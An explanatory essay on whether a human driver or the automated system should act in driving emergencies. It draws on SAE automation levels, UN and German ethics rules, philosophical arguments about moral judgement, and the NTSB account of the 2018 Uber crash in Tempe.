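# Should a human or the car decide in an emergency? The argument for human fallback in automated driving

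## What does it mean to leave an emergency to a human?

An automated car has a system that steers, brakes and watches the road for part or all of a trip. People disagree about who should act in an emergency. Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway while the woman behind the wheel reads a message. The van ahead swerves aside, revealing a broken-down car in the lane two seconds away. Either the system or the woman must now brake or steer.

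Some people think the system may do the ordinary driving but a person should make the last-minute decision in an emergency, because people have intuition and reflexes that a program lacks. They favour human fallback, in which a person must take over when the system cannot handle the situation. Others reply that a car fit for ordinary driving is also fit for emergencies, because it reacts faster and does less harm than a person would.

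The motorway case is a sudden emergency, in which serious harm will follow within a few seconds unless someone or something acts. The car covers about 56 metres in two seconds. To stop within that distance, it must brake hard, slowing by about 6.9 metres per second every second (the speed divided by twice the time available). If the brakes take half a second to take effect, the car must slow by about 9.3 metres per second every second, which is close to the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Whether the woman is responsible for responding depends on the kind of system she has switched on.

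### Who watches and who must act

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving systems into six levels. A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car may run at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway. At Levels 0 and 1, the person still does all or much of the steering and braking. From Level 2 upwards, the system does both, and the levels differ in what the person still has to do.

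| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system cannot cope | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, all the time | The person, at once | Supervising driver |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the car asks or a fault is plain | Standby driver |
| 4 | The system, on the roads and in the weather it is meant for | The system | Passenger |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | Passenger |

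A supervising driver may take their hands off the wheel or their feet off the pedals but must keep watching the road. The system recognises only some of what happens there, and the driver must notice the rest, usually without any warning. Most systems that private buyers can get today require this supervision. Tesla's "full self-driving" on personal cars is a Level 2 system that needs the driver's eyes on the road at all times, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a new Level 2 system from Mercedes that can drive from door to door through a city, provided that someone supervises it throughout. United Nations rules for such assistance systems also require drivers to monitor the surroundings constantly.

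At Level 3, the standby driver may look away but must stay receptive. SAE International distinguishes receptivity from watching with the example of a ringing telephone, which people notice even if they haven't been watching it. The standby driver must respond in this way to a takeover request, the car's signal for a person to start driving. The standby driver should also feel and respond to a burst front tyre that drags the car to the left, even without a takeover request, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

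Few standby drivers exist. BMW and Mercedes have both offered Level 3 systems for use in narrow conditions. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year and that Mercedes was likely to drop its own. Ford and General Motors plan to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028.

In a driverless car, the passenger takes no part in the driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now carries such passengers in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A human may still help the car remotely. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car that it may drive over it. The system still does the driving after the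 assistant's advice. There is time to ask for that advice only because the car has already stopped.

All these roles describe what designers expect people to do, which may differ from what people actually do. In SAE International's scheme, a standby driver who has fallen asleep is still the standby driver.

### Four things that "emergency" covers

The word "emergency" covers at least four different situations, and human fallback means something different in each.

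The mildest case is a foreseeable limit. Every system below Level 5 is designed for certain roads, speeds and weather, and sooner or later a trip may go beyond them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls the end of a motorway stretch a "planned event" because it is known in advance and the system can announce it. Such a planned handover is hardly an emergency in the everyday sense. The regulation also describes an "unplanned event", which designers expect to happen but which cannot be known in advance, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. These events also lead to a takeover request.

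A fault in the system or the car is different, because it may damage the equipment that would otherwise respond. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor and can no longer reliably detect what is in its path. The car issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. A Level 4 car with a failed computing module has to switch to a spare one and bring itself to safety. When nobody takes over and the car slows and stops itself, this is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

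The broken-down car is a case of sudden collision risk. The United Nations regulation defines a collision risk as "imminent" if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent the crash. The motorway scene requires 6.9, so the risk there is imminent. The same is true at any speed above 72 km/h when a standing obstacle is two seconds away. The fallen load in the list of unplanned events can therefore be either kind of emergency, depending on its distance. If it is 300 metres away, the car can ask for help. If it is 50 metres away and the car is travelling at motorway speed, the regulation requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

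The last is a dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants alone. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will probably end in a severe crash with the bus but leaves a small chance that the bus corrects its course and nobody is hurt. Because of that small chance, this is strictly a choice among risks of harm and not among certain harms, as most real dilemmas would be. Goodall writes the calculation that a program would need as

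f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where X is a manoeuvre with its possible outcomes x, P(x | X) is the probability of each outcome if the car takes that manoeuvre, and s(x) is how bad the outcome is. The program adds up the badness of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Estimating the probabilities is the harder engineering. Goodall locates the moral difficulty in s, since somebody has to put deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale.

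SAE International defines fallback as a response only to a failure or a departure from the operating conditions. A stationary car in the lane is neither. Responding to it is part of normal driving, however little time there is, and from Level 3 upwards the system does the normal driving. So the woman reading her message has to brake for the broken-down car if her system is at Level 2, in which case she should not have been reading, but not if it is at Level 3 or 4. Human fallback in the engineers' sense therefore excludes the case people tend to picture when they ask for a human in an emergency. People who want a human to decide in that case must want either a supervising driver or some arrangement that the levels do not describe.

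### Having to act and being free to act

The demand that a person should have the last word is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that the car relies on a person to act, or only that a person may step in if they wish.

A United Nations regulation distinguishes a "transition demand" from a "system override". In a transition demand, the system prompts the driver to take over the driving task. In a system override, the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal, and this input takes priority over the system while it is still running. The regulation allows the driver to override at any time.

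SAE International distinguishes a takeover request from other alerts by what happens if the person does not respond. An alert in a Level 4 car that the motorway is ending may sound just like a takeover request, but it does not count as one because the car can stop safely by itself if the person sleeps through it. The person's freedom to override the system also shrinks as the levels rise. A Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the person asks, because the person may have felt a fault, such as a broken suspension part, that the system is not tracking. A Level 4 system may make the person wait until the car is out of a tight bend, or out of a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. Some driverless cars have no controls for a passenger to use, apart perhaps from an emergency stop.

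Relying on a person to take over in an emergency is harder to justify than letting them override the car. If the car relies on a person, its safety depends on that person being ready every time. A right to override requires only that people who step in unasked help more often than they make things worse. The argument for human fallback is about reliance, so evidence that a driver once prevented an accident by grabbing the wheel is more relevant to the right to override.

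### The two arguments

The argument for the human runs as follows.

1. Rules written in advance cannot settle some emergencies.
2. Human intuition and reflexes suit those emergencies.
3. A person in the car can apply them in time.
4. Responsibility for the outcome should rest with a person.

Therefore a person should decide in those emergencies.

Goodall states the first premise most clearly. A human driver decides how to crash at the moment of crashing, whereas the car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years before, and no list of rules covers every new road design and freak accident. Germany's Ethics Commission came to a similar view in 2017. According to the summary in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, the Commission found dilemmas too complex and unpredictable for anyone to standardise the choice in code. It wanted developers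 to concentrate on avoiding crashes, and cars at the higher levels of automation to reach a safe condition by themselves. It did not conclude that a person should take over. One can therefore accept the first premise without accepting human fallback, which also depends on the other three premises.

The second premise contains more than one claim because "intuition" has two senses here. Expert intuition is fast recognition of what to do, learned from long practice with feedback, as when a driver senses that a cyclist is about to turn. Moral intuition is a fast judgement of right and wrong without conscious reasoning. A reflex, in the loose sense used in this debate, is any fast reaction with little or no deliberation. A person could have one of these and lack the others. The third premise concerns takeover time, the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate steering or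 braking, which experiments can measure. The fourth is a moral claim, and someone could hold it while accepting that the car drives better. In practice, responsibility already depends on the level of automation. S&P Global notes that the driver is liable at Level 2 and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards.

The argument for the machine also has four premises.

1. Ordinary driving already consists of avoiding collisions.
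2. The evidence that earns a car trust in ordinary driving covers emergencies too.
3. The car does less harm in emergencies than a person would.
4. Less harm is what should decide.

Therefore a car trusted with ordinary driving should handle emergencies as well.

The first premise agrees with SAE International's definitions, which make crash avoidance part of the driving task from Level 3 upwards. The second is empirical, and it depends on whether a record built up mostly on uneventful roads is evidence about rare events. Goodall supports the third with reasons rather than crash figures. People in a crash have very little time, a narrow field of view and hardly any practice at the limits of their car's handling, while the computer has been monitoring the road all along. Goodall thus expects the computer to keep control in dangerous situations, in the same paper that finds the car's morals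 fixed in advance. The fourth premise is another moral claim, and it competes directly with the other side's claim about responsibility.

In both arguments, the meaning of "emergency" can change from one premise to the next. For the argument for the human to be valid, a single kind of emergency has to be one that rules written in advance can't handle, suit human intuition and reflexes, and leave a person enough time. The bridge and the bus are the natural example of the first condition, but the natural example of the last is the end of a motorway, which poses no moral problem. The argument for the machine has a similar weakness when the system has a fault or reaches the edge of its operating conditions. SAE International states that a system able to do all the driving may still be unable to perform the fallback, so trusting it to drive does not automatically justify trusting it with the fallback.

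## Does a moral choice on the road need a human at the last moment?

The argument for the human starts from the premise that rules written in advance cannot settle some emergencies. This is most plausible for dilemmas such as Goodall's bus on the bridge, where even perfect braking and steering leave open who gets hurt. People who defend human fallback on moral grounds hold that such a choice calls for moral intuition, which nobody can program, and conclude that the person in the car should choose. But that follows only if the person will choose better than the program at the moment the choice arises, and much of the philosophical argument concerns only the program.

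### The German Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry (then BMVI) appointed an Ethics Commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-industry executives, consumer advocates and a bishop, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules and explains the reasoning behind them. The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird.

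The Commission argues in Rule 8 that nobody can standardise "genuine dilemmatic decisions" in code, such as a choice between one human life and another. In its view, these decisions depend on the actual situation, including what the people in danger do next, so nobody can program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. The Commission also holds that engineers cannot build in an assessment of an accident's consequences that could replace the decision of a responsible driver who can make correct moral judgements.

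The rule also rests on a point of German law. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. A court decides this afterwards, based on the particular circumstances. The Commission doubts that anyone can readily turn such verdicts into general instructions written in advance.

In the commentary's example, a man driving along a hillside road comes upon several children playing. He can go over the cliff and die, or head towards the children and risk killing them. If the car is highly automated, a programmer or a self-learning machine makes this choice for him. Even if most people would endorse the programmer's answer, it comes from outside and is not an intuitive response to the scene. The BMVI Ethics Commission thinks that people would then be heteronomous (governed by a will other than their own) in matters of life and death,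 which is hard to reconcile with a Kantian respect for self-determination.

This argument is strongest when the driver's own life is at stake, and seems much weaker when the driver has to choose among other people. The children on the hillside have no more say in a stranger's split-second decision than in a programmer's, so leaving the choice to the driver doesn't give them any more self-determination. Taxi and bus passengers also leave the choice to somebody else, and few people regard that as an affront to their dignity.

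Two other rules keep the driver from having to take over in a sudden emergency. Rule 17 requires designers to virtually eliminate the need for an abrupt handover, and Rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" by itself. The commentary allows a car to return control when it can no longer guarantee safe driving, but only if the driver gets an appropriate transition period. If there is no time for one, the car keeps control.

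### Whether the rules are consistent

The Commission does not contradict itself, though it may seem to praise the driver's judgement in Rule 8 and then deny the driver any chance to use it in Rules 17 and 19. An argument from Rule 8 to human fallback would have to go as follows.

1. A program cannot judge a dilemma as well as a responsible driver can.
2. A person who takes over without warning judges as a responsible driver would.

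Therefore a person should take over when a dilemma arises.

The BMVI Ethics Commission asserts something like the first premise but never the second. The driver on the hillside is already driving when the children come into view. The woman reading her message on the motorway may have the same moral capacity, but she doesn't know what is in the next lane, or perhaps even that anything is wrong. So one can deny that a machine judges well without concluding that a surprised person should judge. The Commission also concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, where there may be nobody in the car who can drive.

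The "safe condition" raises a more serious difficulty, because a car that brakes in its lane on the hillside road may still hit the children. Braking in lane is then a choice about who bears the risk, and somebody made that choice in advance. A car that must handle emergencies alone will have some default behaviour in a dilemma, even if its designers never thought about dilemmas. If Rule 8 prohibited all advance decisions about who gets hurt, nobody could obey both it and Rule 19.

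The Commission cannot have meant anything so strong, because it makes several such decisions itself. Rule 7 requires programmers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them. It also states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and the commentary compares such programming to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, a policy that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the few it later harms.

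The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. A policy of braking in lane and never swerving might fail it by protecting people on the pavement more than people in the car. The Commission also denies that the aim of reducing injuries overall justifies sacrificing one identified person to save several others. Its members could not agree on the case where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save, so they left it open.

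Rule 8 is best read as the claim that no program for dilemmas can be ethically beyond question. This is probably true, but it would favour the human only if a driver's choice on the hillside were beyond question. That choice is also open to question, because under the law the Commission cites, choosing to kill one person to save others is unlawful even when the driver deserves no blame.

The Commission is more permissive about voluntary intervention by the driver. It says that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom when it discusses whether a driver may overrule the system. This supports a right to override the system, but it does not support relying on the driver.

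### Judgement that no list of rules captures

Philosophers have defended a stronger version of Rule 8, mainly in the debate about weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They want objections that will still hold when the technology has improved and that do not also apply to driverless cars.

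Their first objection is that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning no list of principles can capture it. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about the paper, reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.

Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

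Several arguments support the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will in some cases strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement does not work from general principles, because it always responds to the particulars of a case. The German rule that property should be damaged before people are hurt illustrates McDowell's point. The Commission's own commentary notes that the damaged property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or a power supply on which a whole city depends. The Commission still kept the rule, because it considered the rule technically feasible and likely to work in most cases.

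Philosophers in McDowell's tradition often compare good judgement to perception, which could help the case for human fallback. If the comparison is right, a driver could see at once what matters in a scene, without working through any principles, and having little time would not by itself rule out moral judgement. We need experiments on fast moral choices to find out whether ordinary people can do this in a sudden emergency.

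The first premise is more doubtful. A programmer does not need to write down moral principles to build a machine that responds to morally relevant differences. The post in Philosophical Disquisitions points to machine learning, in which a system infers patterns from many sample cases. Such a system might learn to treat a tanker differently from a parked car even though nobody wrote a rule about tankers. The post also recommends caution about claiming that something is impossible in principle for artificial intelligence, since such claims have tended to turn out false.

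The possibility of machine learning defeats the proof that a machine cannot have moral judgement, but it does not show that any particular car has such judgement. Somebody has to decide which of the sample cases ended well, and there will be few samples because real dilemmas are rare. It is also hard to inspect what a system has learned. The BMVI Ethics Commission therefore wanted to keep systems that go on learning while in use apart from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that they assess situations correctly.

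Even if the uncodifiability argument succeeds, it still matters how often a lack of moral judgement leads to a worse outcome. Purves and colleagues consider three ways in which a weapon can go wrong. It can miss a relevant fact, give the facts the wrong moral weight, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. They concede that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do. The post in Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with invented figures. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the scene, and so selects a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a weapon without moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier, particularly for the sake of the people the soldier would wrongly shoot.

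The reply is stronger for cars than for weapons. A weapon is built to kill, so every use raises the question of whether this person may be killed, which most road emergencies don't. When the van swerves aside on the motorway, everybody agrees that the car should avoid the broken-down vehicle if it can without hitting anyone else. The only difficulty is noticing the vehicle in time and braking hard enough. A person's better moral judgement could improve the outcome only in emergencies that are also dilemmas, and only if the person also understood the situation correctly and carried out the decision well.

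### Reflexes and right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection to letting a machine decide who lives and who dies is that it cannot act for the right reasons, even if its decisions are just as good as a person's. On the accounts they favour, acting for a reason involves something like taking a consideration to count in favour of what one does, and machines have no such attitudes. An autonomous weapon would so resemble a sociopathic soldier, who may obey every law of war without caring about the people those laws protect.

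Other philosophers dispute this even for weapons. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, observes that real soldiers do not always act as they should. He prefers a weapon that cannot act for bad reasons to soldiers who only usually act for good ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judges the argument unsound. Purves and colleagues regard their own objection as one serious reason against such weapons, which a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

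The objection is even weaker when applied to driving, because it draws on just war theory, which requires combatants to have the right intention. Traffic law mostly concerns what drivers did and how much care they took. A driver who brakes for a child only to avoid damaging his car shows poor character, but the child is still safe.

The objection also applies to human reflexes. A driver who swerves by reflex to avoid a shape in the headlights has not considered anyone's interests. If decisions about life and death must be made for the right reasons, her reflex fails that test, as the machine does. Defenders of human fallback therefore cannot claim that the same response has the speed of a reflex and the legitimacy of a decision made for moral reasons.

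A careful driver's reflexes seem to express reasons she accepted long ago, for example when she learned to watch for children near parked cars. If so, reasons adopted before an emergency can count as reasons for what happens in it, and a car's designers also adopt their reasons beforehand. The remaining difference is that the driver's reasons are her own, whereas the passenger is subject to somebody else's. This is the Commission's worry about self-determination again, and it has the same limits when the people at risk are outside the car.

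### A startled reaction and a considered plan

The philosopher Patrick Lin asks why we judge a driver and a programmer so differently for the same outcome. In one of his cases, an automated car has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck approaches from behind, too fast to stop. The car is programmed to avoid rear-end collisions when it safely can, so it turns right. Its passenger avoids a minor neck injury, but the truck hits the children.

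We would probably forgive a driver who did this in fright. But the programmer wrote the instruction long before, with time to think about its consequences. On Lin's account, her decision could look like premeditated homicide if she foresaw a case like this one, or gross negligence if she didn't.

People can draw two opposite conclusions from this contrast. One is that programming a death is worse than causing one in a panic, so a person should make the choice at the time. The other is that a programmer without time pressure can make a better decision than a startled driver, and so should. Lin holds that programmers have a responsibility to do better than drivers who react by reflex.

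A driver's excuse is no evidence that the driver did the right thing. To excuse someone is to withhold blame, usually because the circumstances left them little chance to act well, while to justify what they did is to hold that it was right, or at least permissible. Under the law behind Rule 8, for example, a driver can act unlawfully without being culpable. If anything, an excuse is a reason to doubt that the driver acted rightly, because the fright and lack of time that excuse a bad reaction also make one more likely.

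A driver's panic is excusable, but that is a poor reason to leave a decision to someone who will be panicking, because excusing the driver does not protect the children at the junction. The excuse also does not apply to engineers who design the car to hand every dilemma to its occupant. They make that decision calmly and in advance, so they are answerable for its foreseeable results, even if they would rather avoid the choice.

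Most of what a programmer does seems too far from planning a death to be called "premeditated homicide". She doesn't aim at anyone's death, and she sets a policy for risks whose victims nobody can yet identify. The BMVI Ethics Commission compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk.

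A better argument is that automated cars repeat the same choice. As Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, human drivers settle trade-offs intuitively and case by case, while automated cars have to apply the same trade-offs across the whole fleet. A bad rule therefore harms the same kind of victim every time, whereas the bad reactions of frightened drivers harm people more or less at random. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and is programmed to choose the one wearing a helmet, who is likelier to survive. The program might save lives in such crashes, but it would put riders at extra risk because they protect themselves.

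That is a real objection to some programs, but it is a reason to write a fairer rule, as the Commission tried to do in Rule 9. If a startled occupant made the choice instead, the unfairness would be unpredictable rather than systematic, and there is no particular reason to expect fewer victims.

A programmer has time to deliberate but does not know the particular junction, truck or children involved in an emergency, and a defender of human fallback can still cite this in its favour. However, she does not need to supply those facts herself. In Goodall's formula, people decide beforehand only how bad each outcome is, and the car can estimate the probabilities on the spot. Her lack of knowledge is a problem only when something matters that nobody thought to include, as with Lin's truck. A person might notice such a thing when the car does not, but human fallback would help only if the person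 noticed it within the second or two available and the car detected that it needed human input at that moment.

### Control that people exercise beforehand

If people can settle many of these questions in advance, humans can stay in control without a human at the wheel. Philosophers have developed this idea under the name "meaningful human control." The term came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared a "responsibility gap," in which a machine does wrong and no person is responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a general theory of meaningful human control in 2018.

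*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory's two conditions to cars. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans around it, such as the wish to get home or the duty not to endanger a cyclist. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of control. A system can meet both conditions while no human is operating it.

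If the Level 3 car carrying the woman on the motorway brakes for the broken-down vehicle, it does what she and the people in that vehicle would want, and one can trace its behaviour to the engineers who designed it and the officials who approved it. If the car instead hands her the wheel two seconds before impact, she steers, but the car's path may not reflect any reason of hers because she has not yet understood what is happening. One could trace the crash to her, but she had hardly any chance to prevent it. Judged by these two conditions, the last-moment handover gives people less control.

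Drivers' sense of control is a poor guide here. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues searched interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for remarks about how the car drove and how safe it felt. They found 26 remarks from drivers who felt safe about its braking, including seven where the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some of the drivers in those seven cases felt safe because they could quickly take over. These supervising drivers were describing their own impressions, so the interviews show what reassures people, not whether they could have prevented a crash.

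The theory leaves open whose reasons the car should track when people's reasons conflict. In a 2025 study, Suryana and colleagues presented 18 experts with a mild conflict of this kind. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid it to cross into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. The resulting framework lets a car depart from the law in limited ways "when appropriately justified".

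This is some evidence that people can plan for exceptions as well as rules. A follower of McDowell would reply that the quoted phrase relies on the same judgement the framework was supposed to spell out, and for now that reply seems fair. The study also dealt with an everyday manoeuvre with time to wait, so it cannot show that the same method would work for the bridge or the hillside.

Some philosophers think the question is political rather than moral. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez distinguish the moral question "What shall I do?" from the political question "What shall we do?" On this view, a driver whose brakes fail faces the moral question, but an automated car faces neither, because it isn't a moral agent. A community collectively chooses how automated cars behave in emergencies, based on its aims and means. Asking what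 the car should decide on the bridge is therefore a misleading way of asking what regulations people should adopt.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues propose letting each community choose and rank its own ultimate ends. Their proposal explains why the search for a programmer with perfect moral intuition seems misguided, but a community might rank the safety of car owners above that of pedestrians. The BMVI Ethics Commission limits what people may choose. It follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims.

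Whoever makes the rules can revise them. In Rule 8 the Commission asks for an independent public agency to collect and analyse the lessons of accidents involving automated cars. After a crash like the one at Lin's junction, such an agency could find the instruction that sent the car out of the truck's way and have it changed in every car that uses it. By contrast, when a court excuses a frightened driver, other drivers remain just as likely to make the same mistake.

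## Why does human fallback appeal to programmers and manufacturers?

If people decide in advance how a car should behave in an emergency, someone has to write the instructions and take responsibility for the results. Human fallback relieves programmers and manufacturers of some of that work and responsibility. They don't have to write rules about whom to hit, and they can make the car less likely to brake hard on uncertain evidence. They can also sell a system before it can handle rare situations, and much of the liability stays with the driver.

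Companies seldom publish their reasons for a design. Some of their motives for human fallback are on record, mainly because a fatal crash in 2018 led federal investigators to ask Uber why its test cars worked as they did. Other motives are inferences from what a company stood to gain, and they deserve less confidence.

### Leaving the hard choice to the driver

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) answers nine objections to research on how automated cars should make ethical choices. The fifth is that at Levels 2 and 3 "a human will always be available to take control", so the human will make the ethical decisions. If that were right, no programmer would have to decide how bad each crash outcome is.

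Goodall replies that the human may not be available in practice. On an empty test track, people in cars that kept their lane by themselves turned their heads away more and did other things, even with a researcher present, and a quarter of them read. A Level 3 car gives some warning, but the driver may need a lot of it. American guidance for road designers allows a driver travelling at 100 km/h 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to something unusual. Radar at the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. Sensors have improved since, but a longer range would not help in the motorway case, where the van hides the broken-down car until it is two seconds away. If an emergency leaves less time than the driver needs, the car stays in control and makes the ethical decision by default.

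Programmers have good reason to wish the fifth objection were true. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, writes in Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016) that he could imagine coding an algorithm to choose between victims, but would not want to write it or be accountable for it, because by definition it is going to do something bad. His informed guess is that most developers would avoid the decision if they could.

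However, Templeton does not suggest giving the decision to the driver. He thinks the simplest way to avoid the decision is to program the car to obey the law, which generally means staying in its lane even if somebody has run into that lane. For unclear cases, he proposes that regulators appoint a panel whose rulings would absolve any developer who followed them. Both solutions would work in a car with no driver, so a programmer's wish to avoid choosing victims is no reason to prefer human fallback. Templeton also guesses that such choices arise about once in 100 billion miles, or 200,000 lifetimes of driving. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a hundred, a manufacturer would gain little by keeping a driver ready just for these choices.

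### Avoiding false alarms

Designers have to decide how much evidence of danger a car needs before it brakes hard. If it needs little, it will sometimes brake hard for a plastic bag, which is unpleasant for the passengers and may cause the car behind to hit it. If it needs a lot, it will sometimes brake too late to avoid hitting a person. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given set of sensors, designers can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other. Human fallback seems to avoid this tradeoff, because the car can wait for strong evidence while a person responds to any danger it misses.

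Uber's Advanced Technologies Group relied on a person in this way when it tested an automated driving system in modified Volvo XC90s. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system counted a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert that it had begun.

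Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Passenger comfort is a less certain motive, since Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017.

After the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. Delay makes a collision harder to avoid, so a hazard that already required more braking than the limits allowed would require even more a second later, unless it had moved out of the way or had never been there. This meant that only the operator could brake hard in a real emergency that persisted.

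Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. The reasons were technical, but disabling these features removed a safeguard that did not depend on the operator.

### The crash in Tempe

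On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself at about 72 km/h along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
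|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, classified as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object, assumed to be static | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
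| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first static and then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around it; action suppression begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | |
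| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

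Even without the one-second pause, the system could not have braked as hard as the car was able to. When it recognised the emergency, the car had roughly 20 metres left. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which at its speed would also have stopped it in roughly 20 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have just avoided the collision or, more probably, greatly reduced the speed of impact, since brakes take a moment to build up force. But the system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it from zero by 5 metres per second squared each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

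An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. But Vasquez, the operator, had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the route 73 times before with the system driving. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails.

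Uber had made it easier for the operator to stop checking the road. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. It also rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Uber knew that operators did not always watch the road, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine.

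The Volvo's own braking system might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these figures may be optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reconstructed the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed down significantly.

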